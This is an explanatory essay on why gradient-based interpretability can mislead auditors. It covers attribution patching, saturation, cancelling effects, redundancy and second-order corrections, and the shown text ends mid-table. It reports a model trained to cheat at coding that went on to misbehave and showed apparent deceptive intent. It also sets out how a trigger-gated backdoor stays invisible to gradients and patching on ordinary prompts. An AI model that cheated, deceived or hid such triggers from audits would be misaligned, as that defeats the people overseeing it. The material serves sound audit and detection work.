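# When gradients mislead about what a model represents or intends

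## What a gradient measures and what people infer from it

A gradient measures how fast an output number changes when a number it depends on changes by a tiny amount. Engineers use gradients to train neural networks. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it, compute gradients on trained models to find out which parts of the input or network an output depended on. Early versions highlighted the pixels that an image classifier's answer was sensitive to. By 2026, people were citing gradient-based results in safety audits as evidence of what a language model represents and even intends.

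*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports one such reading. Gurnee and colleagues studied a language model that other researchers had given documents describing coding cheats and then trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and went on to misbehave in ways that nobody had directly trained. They asked it for a function that checks credit-card numbers, a request unrelated to deception. They forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the model's internal state at that word with the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to list the words a state makes the model more likely to say. The list was full of "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". A control version of the model, without the training in cheating, gave "code", "request" and "prompt". Gurnee and colleagues described what they had found as "a representation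 of deceptive intent".

Now suppose the same finding appears in an audit report on a model that nobody rigged, and someone has to decide whether that model has a hidden goal. The evidence is a table of derivatives, and it takes several separate inferences to get from there to a conclusion about purpose. A reader can accept the early inferences and still reject the last.

### The numbers inside a language model

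Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Training fixes the model's weights, which the model uses to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, for each text. At every token position it keeps one long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high logit.

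A logit is a single number that depends on many activations in the layers below it, and we can ask how much the logit would change if any one of those activations changed.

### Gradient, first-order approximation, Jacobian

The function f(x) = x² has gradient 2x, which is 6 at x = 3. If we approximate the function near that point by a straight line with slope 6, the predicted change in output for a step of +0.1 is 6 × 0.1 = +0.60, close to the true change of 3.1² − 3² = +0.61. For a step from 3 to 0, the predicted change is 6 × (−3) = −18, twice the true change of −9. That prediction would put the output at 9 − 18 = −9, but x² is never negative.

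The gradient was correct both times. For this function, the true change after a step δ is 6δ + δ², and the straight line keeps only the first term. The omitted term is negligible at δ = 0.1, where it is 0.01, but at δ = −3 it is 9. Interpretability researchers often want to know the effect of a large step, such as removing a component or replacing its value with the one it has on some other text.

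With many inputs the gradient is a list of rates, one for each input. To predict the effect of a combined step, multiply each rate by the step in that input and add up the products:

F(a + δ) ≈ F(a) + ∇F(a) · δ

Here a is the list of current values, δ is the list of steps, and ∇F(a) is the gradient at a. This is the first-order approximation. A first-order method is any method that relies on it, and so treats the model as a straight-line function around one point.

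When there are several outputs as well as several inputs, the rates fill a table, the Jacobian. Let two inputs x and y produce two outputs, u = xy and v = x² + y. At x = 3, y = 2 the Jacobian is:

| | rate for x | rate for y |
|---|---|---|
| u = xy | 2 | 3 |
| v = x² + y | 6 | 1 |

If x changes by +0.1 and y by −0.2, the first row predicts a change in u of 2 × 0.1 + 3 × (−0.2) = −0.40, and the second predicts a change in v of 6 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.2) = +0.40. The true changes are −0.42 and +0.41. The table's entries depend on x and y. At x = 0, y = 0, three of the four are zero, although the function is the same. In a transformer, the inputs might be the entries of the residual stream at a middle layer and the outputs its entries at the last layer. If the vector has 4,000 entries, the Jacobian holds 16 million rates, which differ from one text to another.

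### From rates to scores

An attribution is a score for how much an input or an internal component contributed to an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. More than one method uses gradients to do this quickly.

The oldest and plainest is saliency, the size of the gradient with its sign removed:

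saliency of xᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

For x² at x = 3, the saliency is 6. In an image classifier, each pixel gets such a score, and the scores form a heat map. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so for text the gradient is taken with respect to the vector of numbers that represents the token. Barez and colleagues point out that a saliency map can mark an influential region of an image without showing how the model represents those pixels or what later layers do with them.

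Gradient times input, in the form that Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives it, multiplies each rate by the value the input actually has:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps an input that is barely present from getting much credit, however steep the slope. For x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6 and the score is 18. This is the first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if x went to zero, and it is twice the actual fall of 9. The multiplication also implicitly compares the input with zero, which may not be a sensible stand-in for "absent". Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a path from a chosen reference point to the input, to account for the whole difference in output between them.

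Different attribution methods give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An audit that doesn't name its attribution method leaves out a choice that could have changed the ranking it reports.

Activation patching does without the gradient and runs the experiment. A researcher takes two prompts, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and picks one number to watch, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The model processes both prompts. Then it processes the French prompt again, except that one activation, a, now has the value it had on the Italian prompt, a + δ. Everything downstream runs as usual. In the notation of *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026),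 with M for the number being watched, the effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If Δ is large and negative, putting Italy's value in that place pushed the model from Paris towards Rome.

Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from the gradient, without the rerun:

estimated Δ = ∇M(a) · δ

In the earlier x² example, with a = 3 and a replacement value of 0, patching gives −9 and attribution patching gives −18. The difference is attribution patching's error, and measuring it in a particular case requires some of the computation that the method was meant to save.

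### Why anyone accepts the estimate

Researchers use gradients to approximate patching because patching takes so much computation. It needs a separate run of the model for each component on each prompt, and according to *AtP* (2024), state-of-the-art models may have billions of candidate components or more, if one counts finely. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that for n examples and k components, patching takes a number of runs proportional to n times k, while attribution patching takes a number proportional to n alone. With 1,000 pairs of prompts and 10,000 components, patching takes ten million runs, while attribution patching takes 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes.

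This saves computation because of the way computers calculate gradients. A backward pass starts at the output number and works towards the input one layer at a time. At each layer it uses the chain rule from calculus to combine the rates it already has for the layer above with the local rates of the layer it is crossing. One pass therefore gives a rate for every activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses this to score the connections between components, getting the rates for all of them from one ordinary backward pass. Each pass covers only one output number, so the straightforward method of computing a full Jacobian with 4,000 outputs takes 4,000 backward passes.

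A gradient can scan a whole model in seconds where patching might take weeks, so people working on large models will keep using gradients. However, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that the linear estimate misses the curvature of a finite patch and its errors can be large. Bau Lab advises students to explore with the fast methods and then confirm the high scores by intervening on the model. This is easy to do for a shortlist of twenty components, but it is less likely to catch a component that was left off the shortlist because its gradient score was misleadingly low.

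### Five kinds of claim

People who report gradient evidence make claims of very different strength, often in similar words. Applied to the credit-card example, they run like this:

| Claim | In the credit-card case |
|---|---|
| A tiny change here would shift the output | Nudging the activation at "I" would raise the score of "secretly" |
| Replacing this activation would shift the output by a given amount | With an activation from another prompt in its place, the score of "secretly" would fall by two logits |
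| The activation carries information X | An observer could tell from the activation whether the context involves deception |
| The model uses X for this output | The code comes out differently because of that information |
| The model is pursuing a goal | The model is trying to deceive the user |

Researchers often slip from one row to a lower one. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the method behind each. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study that assigned a strength to common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely by convention. But readers outside the field will not know the convention and will probably take the stronger reading.

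A gradient is enough to support the claim about a tiny change, on the text where it was computed. Researchers seem to disagree about whether even that claim is causal. Gurnee and colleagues speak of a "first-order causal effect", while Sarpong and Commey class all gradient-based attribution as associational unless one adds assumptions about how the data arose. Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies what is being changed. The causal reading is easier to justify inside a network, where a researcher can change one activation and leave the others at that layer alone. As that change shrinks, its effect per unit of change approaches the gradient. Outside the network, features change together. The gradient of a credit score with respect to income does not predict the effect of a raise, because a raise would also change the applicant's savings, debts and address.

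To claim a definite effect for a replacement, researchers have to make the replacement and rerun the model, or at least do this often enough to know how large the estimate's error is. The result then holds for the replacement value, output number and prompts they tested. Joshi and colleagues list inferring a general causal role from local sensitivity as one of the standard gaps in the field, since a component that matters on the tested inputs may not matter on others.

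Patching shows which activation affects the answer, but not what information that activation carries. The Italian activation that changed the answer might have carried the country, the language, or the fact that the word begins with a vowel. To identify the information, researchers collect texts labelled for a property and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation h. A linear probe predicts g(Wh + b), where training sets W and b, and g turns the result into a label or a probability. High accuracy on new texts means that the information can be read from the activation.

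A flexible enough probe can learn almost anything, even meaningless labels. Barez and colleagues describe the usual remedy, from Hewitt and Liang, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones reveals little about the model. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech.

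Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has association at the bottom, intervention in the middle, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case, at the top. Probing provides evidence of association, and patching provides evidence from intervention. The claim about information is therefore based on causally weaker evidence than the claim about replacement, although it is more specific because it names a content. Neither kind of evidence can substitute for the other. An auditor who finds a large patching effect and an accurate deception probe in the same layer still lacks a reason to think the two findings concern the same thing.

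To join them the researcher has to intervene on the information itself. Amnesic probing, a method of Elazar and colleagues, takes the direction w that the probe learned and removes it from the activation:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

The new activation h̃ has no component along w, so that probe can no longer read the property from it. If the model then does worse at the task, it was using the removed information, unless the removal also damaged something else. If performance doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information in another form or reach the same answer without it. The complementary test patches only the component along w from one text into another and checks whether the output changes to match.

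Joshi and colleagues use refusal, a model's declining of a harmful request, to illustrate what such results can show. If a layer's activations predict refusal, we can say that refusal is decodable at that layer, and if altering them changes how often the model refuses, that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer is the refusal mechanism, because other pathways may do the same job and a direction that changes the behaviour may mix several concepts. They call such a direction a "control handle", which seems suitably modest.

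A model translating a murder mystery can illustrate the difference between representing something, using that representation and intending something. The model represents poisoning, in the sense that something in its activations reliably goes with poisoning in the text. It uses that representation, since removing it would worsen the choice of words in the next sentence. It does not follow that the model intends to poison anyone. To intend an outcome, in the sense that matters to an auditor, is to select actions because they bring it about, and to select different actions when circumstances require them.

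A claim that a model has a goal needs three kinds of evidence. The supposed goal has to predict behaviour in situations that nobody used to infer it, including situations where the model would have to pursue the same end by unfamiliar means. Removing the representation thought to encode the goal should change those behaviours together and leave unrelated abilities intact. The evidence must also rule out the more mundane explanations that the model is processing deception as a topic, has recognised a trap, or has picked up a vocabulary.

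In the credit-card case, the vocabulary explanation is plausible. Gurnee and colleagues applied the readout to four versions of the model from successive stages of training. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent in a version trained on documents describing coding cheats, before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and later safety training weakened it without removing it, so the readout does follow the model's conduct to some degree. But "fraud" can appear near the top of the list whether a model intends to commit fraud or has just read a lot about it.

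## Checking whether a near-zero gradient means no influence

Researchers who patch only the components with the highest gradient scores will find scores that are wrongly high but miss those that are wrongly low. This is a problem for an auditor, who may want to report that a component has no influence on the model's behavior.

A near-zero gradient does show that a tiny change would barely move the output. A large change may still move it a long way.

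### Outputs that have levelled off

The standard small example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It uses the ReLU, a function found throughout neural networks: ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The example is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger x. This levelling-off is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so saliency and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, although x is the only input and setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

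Sundararajan and colleagues generalized the example into a requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs in only one feature from the baseline, the reference input against which we measure change, and the two outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement, but integrated gradients meet it by averaging the gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

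In a smooth function the gradient shrinks without reaching zero, which makes the problem harder to notice. Take f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x):

| x | output | gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.713 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |

At x = 1, the straight-line estimate of the effect of setting x to zero is −0.034. The true effect is −0.993, nearly 30 times larger. A ranking by estimated effect size would place x below an input with a true effect of 0.05 and an accurate gradient. A reader couldn't tell from the estimate alone that the function rises steeply before leveling off near x = 1.

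### Attention that has settled on one token

Softmax, a function used in transformers' attention heads, saturates in the same way. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information to copy.

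With two tokens, the weight on the first depends only on the gap g between their scores:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

When attention is split between two tokens and the first token's score is 10 higher, the first token gets 99.995% of the weight, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the score gap is about 0.000045. If a patch reverses the gap, from 10 to −10, the gradient estimate of the change in weight is −20 × 0.000045, or about −0.0009. The actual change is −0.9999, about 1,100 times larger, because nearly all the attention moves to the other token.

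An attention head that puts 99.995% of its weight on one token may well be doing something the model does reliably and often. If so, saturation hides some of the mechanisms researchers most want to find.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed the gradient estimate as a fast linear approximation to activation patching. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, published *AtP*, a systematic study of where that approximation fails. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, they paired the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" with the same prompt about Beijing, patched the largest model's attention components one at a time, and compared the ranking by true effect with the ranking by gradient. Many of the components ranked far too low by gradient were queries and keys, often ones where patching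 moved a lot of attention.

Their repair calculates the softmax step exactly. The researcher runs the model on both prompts. To correct for a query, they combine the query from one prompt with the keys from the other and apply the softmax, which gives the attention weights that the patch would produce. They then use the gradient only to estimate how the change in weights affects the output. If each unit of weight on the first token in the example above adds 3 logits, plain attribution patching estimates an effect of about −0.003 logits, and the repaired version estimates −3. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. On the Barcelona prompts, this repair alone removed most of the errors among attention components.

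### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues also found errors that were not caused by flat regions. A component can affect the output directly, by adding something to the residual stream that raises a logit, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. The two effects often have opposite signs.

Suppose a component directly raises a logit by 5.0 but also causes a later layer to lower it by 4.5, so its true effect is +0.5. If the gradient gets the direct part right but overestimates the indirect part by 10%, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. A slightly larger error could have made the estimate zero.

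GradDrop fixes this by breaking up the cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero, and then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, the pass that leaves out the compensating layer gives an estimate of 5.0, because nothing is left to cancel the direct effect. In a model with 24 layers, the averaged score would be about 0.27, up from 0.05. That is still well below the true 0.5, but it might be enough to get the component onto the shortlist. The method is meant for ranking, and Kramár and colleagues did not test how closely its scores match the true sizes.

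To check that cancellation was the cause, they divided the direct effect by the total effect for each of the three neurons that GradDrop had rescued most dramatically. The ratios for two of them were 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that had any direct effect. So indirect effects cancelled most of those two neurons' direct effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its result. Two indirect effects may have cancelled each other instead.

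Sometimes the effects do cancel, say at +5.0 and −5.0. Activation patching, like the gradient, will then give a total of zero. It would be correct to report "no net effect on this logit" but wrong to report "not involved", because a net effect would appear as soon as further training altered the compensating layer.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a component's influence. If a component adds 2 logits on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, its mean effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues found that such cancellation is frequent, so they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. This averaging also made GradDrop less useful, because whether direct and indirect effects cancel tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts.

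These failures were uncommon on the two pairs of prompts that the team had chosen to give clean results. Using the gradient, the team found 90% of the important components with far less computation than patching everything. That is accurate enough for someone who wants to know roughly how a model does a task, but an auditor looking for one hidden component has more reason to worry about the other 10%.

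### Two components with the same information

A gradient can also vanish where attention is evenly split. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens, whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If the first token's attention score is removed, the softmax shifts its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If both scores are removed, the weight goes to the third token and the output falls to 0.

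The gradient shows why. Write sⱼ for the weight on token j and gⱼ for how much the output would gain from each extra unit of that weight. The gradient of the output with respect to the token's score is

sⱼ × (gⱼ − weighted average of all the g's)

Raising one token's score takes weight away from the others, so the output changes only if that token's value differs from the average. Here both are 1, so the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do, still gives zero, as does patching one score at a time, because the output stays the same.

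To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues looked for cases where several tokens contributed substantially to a head's output. They removed the two largest attention scores separately and then together. In Llama 3.2 1B, on a fact-checking dataset, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They measured the effects at the attention layer, using gradients to weigh the changes, so that compensation elsewhere in the model would not affect the comparison. The experiment is therefore good evidence of redundancy within attention heads, but weaker evidence of how much that redundancy matters for the final answer.

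Their method, GIM, keeps the model's forward pass and changes its backward pass in three places. The main change recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. If the three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and 0, the third token has 0.3% of the weight at the normal temperature, and the gradient for the first is close to zero. At a temperature of 2, the third token has 3.9%, the average value drops below 1, and the gradient for the first token becomes several times larger. GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations, as a constant. Where the model multiplies two quantities together, GIM halves the gradient for each, so that their effect is split between them instead of counted in full for both.

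Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models and six datasets by deleting input tokens in the order of their scores. If the ranking is good, deleting the top tokens should make the model's answer much worse. For Llama 3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the average relative drop was 0.69 with GIM's ranking and 0.18 with gradient times input. GIM did best on most combinations of model and dataset, though another method, AttnLRP, did best on several. For ranking internal components instead of input tokens, GIM did best in the early layers, and integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones.

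The temperature change made some results worse on one model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and Edin and colleagues could not establish why. They also could not show that correcting self-repair caused the improved scores elsewhere, because a higher temperature alters the gradient in other ways too.

Edin and colleagues argue that a redundant component deserves credit if it contributed in the original run. They borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal. The prisoner would still have died without one of the shots, yet both soldiers are responsible. By the same reasoning, both tokens in the earlier example contributed to the output. In their view, a component that starts to contribute only after another has been removed deserves no credit, because it did nothing in the original run.

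I think the right score depends on how someone plans to use it. If they want to stop a behaviour by disabling one component, zero is correct, and GIM's higher score would mislead them. If they want to find everything in the model that carries a piece of information, they would miss both copies by relying on a score of zero.

### Flat stretches along a path

Averaging gradients over several points reduces the risk of landing on a flat spot, but some of the points may be flat too. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found this in circuit discovery, the search for a small set of connections inside a model that is enough to perform a task. In one task, a sentence introduces Amy and Laura and breaks off as Laura is about to hand someone a snack, and the model should continue with "Amy". The corrupted version replaces the second "Laura" with a third name, so "Amy" is no longer the clear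 answer.

When the activation for one connection was moved in a straight line from its value on the original sentence to its value on the corrupted one, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Samples from those stretches add almost nothing to the average except noise.

EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards the output it gives with the corrupted activation. Such a path tends to stay where changing the activation still changes the output.

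Zhang and colleagues then kept the top-scoring 2.5% of connections in GPT-2 Small, fed corrupted activations through all the others, and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

| Method | Names task | Years task | Time on names task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| Average along a straight line | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

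In the years task, the model completes a date range with a later year. A single gradient already did well there, which left little to gain. The improvement on the names task was large, but it took nearly five times as much computation as the straight line. Using more than five steps sometimes made the results worse. All the experiments used GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a current model would benefit.

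The later paper *When Attribution Patching Lies* suggests that repairing individual flat spots has limited benefit. It compares the curvature at a component with the curvature of the whole network's response to a change in that component. Across three model families, the whole-network curvature was between 2 and 66 times larger than the curvature at the component, and almost uncorrelated with it. Most of the error in attribution patching therefore arises further downstream, so a component's gradient can mislead even when the component passes every check at the nearest softmax. The paper criticises both GIM and the repairs by Kramár and colleagues for relying on local information.

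### A trigger that ordinary prompts never reach

All the components so far were doing something on the prompts where the researcher computed the gradient. Hidden behaviour may involve components that do nothing until a particular input arrives. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until its prompt contains a trigger such as a certain phrase or date. A minimal version is

y = task + 5 ReLU(t − 1)

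Here y is the logit for some harmful action, "task" is the contribution from ordinary processing, and t is an activation that measures how strongly the trigger is present. On an ordinary prompt, t is 0, so the ReLU's output and the gradient of y with respect to t are both 0. When the trigger appears, t rises to 3 and the ReLU term adds 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 logits, which is enough to turn a very unlikely action into the most likely one.

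Collecting more ordinary prompts doesn't help. If t varies between 0 and 0.9 over 10,000 of them, the gradient is exactly zero on each one, and so is the average. Integrated gradients between any two of these prompts are also zero. Activation patching gives zero too, because it only swaps one value below 1 for another. Over this range the model gives the same outputs and gradients as a model with no backdoor, so no method that relies on them can tell the two models apart.

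Second-order corrections fail here too, since the curvature of a flat line is also zero. The reliability score in *When Attribution Patching Lies* divides by the gradient estimate, so it is undefined when that estimate is zero. By convention, the paper flags every such component as unreliable. That warning is right, but the correction it then applies would add nothing in this case.

Many transformers use smoother functions than the ReLU, but their gradients can also mislead about the trigger's effect. With GELU, a common smooth alternative, the gradient at t = 0 is about −0.42. Linear extrapolation from that gradient gives a drop of about 1.2 in the logit when t is raised to 3, but the logit would actually rise by about 10.6. If the threshold were at 6 instead of 1, the gradient at t = 0 would be practically zero again.

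On a triggered prompt, where t = 3, the gradient is 5, and patching in the ordinary value of t removes all 10 logits. But if only one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, the average gradient is 0.0005, and anyone who looks only at averages will miss the effect. Kramár and colleagues found a harmless version of this in components that responded to only one name and so got little weight in an average over many names. Recording the largest value for each component as well as the mean helps catch such cases.

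An auditor who has no prompt containing the trigger can still push activations beyond their ordinary range and watch the output. In the toy formula, raising t through 1, 2 and 3 would reveal the jump. It is harder to know what to push in a residual stream with 4,000 entries, which has far more possible directions than anyone could test. Large artificial changes can also produce strange outputs in a model that has no backdoor. The auditor could instead read the weights, because the connection of strength 5 exists whether or not anything activates it. That connection is easy to spot in the toy formula, but in a real model it would be one weight among billions.

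### What to do with a near-zero gradient

The first step is to check whether the output has levelled off. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) plots the output logit of an image classifier as the input changes gradually from a black image to the real one. The logit typically rises sharply over a short stretch, called the decision region, and then stays flat. In one example, it rose from 0 to 7.2 within the first fifth of the path. Gradients from the decision region picked out the object in the image much more clearly than gradients from the flat part. One can make the same plot for an internal activation by moving it in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another and recording the output and gradient at each step. If the gradient is small at the end but large earlier on, the component is saturated.

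With enough steps, the gradients along the path should account for the difference in output between its two ends. If the output differs by 3 logits and the gradients account for only 0.2, the sampled points have missed the place where the output changes.

The choice of output also matters, because probabilities saturate just as attention weights do. Suppose "Paris" leads its only serious alternative by 10 logits, and one activation contributes 6 of them. Removing that activation lowers the probability of "Paris" from 99.995% to 98.2%, which looks trivial, and the gradient of the probability predicts a drop of only 0.03 percentage points. Log probability has the same weakness when the model is this confident. The difference between the two logits falls from 10 to 4, and its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more certain. But as Kramár and colleagues note, someone has to choose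 the alternative token, and the choice may be arbitrary when many continuations are plausible.

After that, the researcher should patch some components with low scores. Kramár and colleagues offer a way to do this without testing each one. They set aside the top-ranked components, 1,024 in their example, and repeatedly patch random groups of the rest. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that included it with the average effect of the groups that didn't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any effect that the gradient could have missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, which fails for redundant components like the two tokens in the self-repair example. Where redundancy seems likely, the researcher has to patch the suspected components at the same time.

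How a researcher may report a zero depends on which of these checks it has survived:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The gradient is near zero on one prompt | A tiny change to this activation barely moves this logit on this prompt |
| The gradient is near zero at every point tested between two values, and the output is the same at both ends | The logit probably changes little anywhere between those values |
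| Replacing the activation leaves the logit unchanged | Swapping in this value, on its own, has no net effect on this prompt |
| Replacing it along with its likely substitutes leaves the logit unchanged | Swapping in these values for the whole group has no net effect on this prompt |

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution score is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it, and that researchers should publish those assumptions with the score. For a score of zero, that means naming the prompts, the output and the range of values tested. For the backdoored model, researchers could honestly write: "On 10,000 ordinary prompts, t stayed below 1 and had no measurable effect on the logit. We did not test higher values."

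## Checking whether a small-change estimate holds for a large change

In the backdoored model, the gradient on ordinary prompts did not show the trigger's effect. More often, the gradient is nonzero, and the estimate's error grows with the size of the patch. Calculus gives a formula for this error, and researchers can compute its leading term without running the patch.

### Where the error comes from

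Suppose an activation moves from a to a + δ in many tiny steps. Each step changes the output by the gradient at that point times the step, and these changes add up to the true effect. Attribution patching uses the starting gradient for every step, so its estimate can be wrong if the gradient changes along the way.

The second derivative, H, is the rate at which the gradient changes. If H is constant, the gradient has changed by Hδ by the end of the journey, so its average value is the starting gradient plus ½Hδ. Multiplying that average by δ gives

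true effect = gradient × δ + ½Hδ²

If H itself changes along the way, there is also a remainder. This is Taylor's theorem. For an activation with many entries, H becomes the Hessian, a table holding one second derivative for each pair of entries:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

δᵀHδ is the sum, over every pair of entries, of their two steps multiplied together and by the Hessian's value for that pair. This Hessian term grows with the square of the step, and in a smooth enough network the remainder grows at most with the cube. Halving the step halves the estimate and cuts the leading error to a quarter.

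Take M(a) = a − a² at a = 0, where the gradient is 1 and the second derivative is −2:

| Step | Estimate | True effect | Error | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 2 |

The same gradient gives a good estimate of the small step's effect, a large estimate for a step that has no effect, and an estimate with the wrong sign for a step of 2. Because the second derivative is constant here, the Hessian term accounts for the whole error.

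The last column is a score that Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang propose in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. It divides the size of the Hessian term by the size of the estimate:

score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M(a) · δ|)

For the step of 2, the reliability score is 8 / 4 = 2. Despite its name, a high score means that the estimate is unreliable. At a score of 0.1, the leading error is a tenth of the estimate, and at a score of 1 it is as large as the estimate. The score does not show the direction of the error. For a + a², a step of 1 also scores 1, but the true effect is 2, double the estimate, so a ranking would place the component too low instead of too high.

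### Components that only matter together

The Hessian also records how changing one component alters the effect of changing another. A simple example is f(a, b) = ab at a = 0, b = 0. The gradient with respect to a is b, and the gradient with respect to b is a, so both are zero. Setting only one of them to 1 leaves the output at 0, but setting both a and b to 1 raises it to 1.

The Hessian of this function has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. With both steps equal to 1, ½δᵀHδ is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1, which is exactly right. But correcting one component at a time uses only the diagonal entries, so it gives zero for each. Activation patching also gives zero for each if it changes them one at a time. Single patches therefore miss the effect both here, where both components are needed to produce it, and in the self-repair example, where either token is enough.

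Testing every pair of heads takes a lot of compute. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which make 523,776 pairs, and some effects may depend on three heads at once. Interactions between heads also seem to be large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compares each head's own curvature in Qwen3-8B with the combined curvature from its interactions with other heads. The interactions were typically about 6 times larger when the comparison included 32 heads, and 77 times larger when it included all 1,152. Patching a single head never triggers these interactions, but removing a group of heads does, so the sum of their separate effects can be a poor guide to their joint effect.

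### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Correcting a neuron's score with the curvature of its own activation function fails because that local curvature is a poor guide to the curvature of the whole network. When Zhang and Wang tried this correction, errors exceeded 750%, which is worse than leaving the estimates uncorrected.

They therefore compute the Hessian term for the whole network. For an activation with 4,000 entries the Hessian has 16 million values, but the correction needs only its product with one known step, δ. The procedure is:

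1. Run the model and compute the gradient, keeping the record of how the computer calculated it.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient and δ, which is a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ, the Hessian-vector product.
4. Take the dot product with δ, halve it and add it to the original estimate.

The gradient of a − a² is 1 − 2a, and multiplying it by δ gives (1 − 2a)δ. The derivative of that product with respect to a is −2δ. Multiplying this by δ and halving gives −δ², the missing term.

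A single correction can overshoot when the remainder is large. For M(a) = 1 − exp(−a), the true effect of a step of 3 from a = 0 is 0.95. The gradient estimate is 3, and the Hessian term subtracts 4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which has the wrong sign and is further from the true effect than the gradient estimate. To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide the step into equal parts and recompute the gradient and the Hessian term at the start of each. In this example, five parts give 0.88 and ten give 0.93. Doubling the number of parts cuts the error to about a quarter, as expected from the theory.

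They tested the correction on five families of models, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were the names and years tasks from the circuit experiments above, plus factual completion. For the names task they swapped the names, and for the other two they replaced one token with a random one. The output number was the log probability of the correct next token. They took the five heads with the largest effects under activation patching, averaged the errors of their estimates, and divided by the range of true effects:

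| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
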